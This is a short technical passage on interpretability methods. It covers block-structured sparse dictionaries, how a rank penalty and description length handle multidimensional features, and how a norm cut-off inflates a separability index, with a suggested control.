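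Penalising unused directions helps only partly. In a synthetic test with blocks of size 10, SASA's penalty reduced the effective rank of blocks for one-dimensional features from 7.1 to 4.2, still far from 1. Description length also doesn't distinguish a circle from two independent features with equal variances, because Fel and colleagues estimate the bits needed for a block's coordinates from their variances alone. Putting two features that often occur together into one block can save bits, since one label then covers both.

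The separability and mixture indices therefore have to be computed for each block, as they are for a group of latents. Using blocks avoids clustering errors, but selecting blocks by their norm distorts the separability index. Suppose a block holds two independent Gaussian features of equal variance, and the dictionary selects it only when its norm exceeds two standard deviations. This cut-off removes the centre of the cloud, leaving a thick ring, and raises the index from 0 to about 1 bit, twice the level below which Engels and colleagues treated synthetic clouds as probably separable. A suitable control would draw independent coordinates with the same variances, apply the same cut-off, and check whether the real block scores higher.
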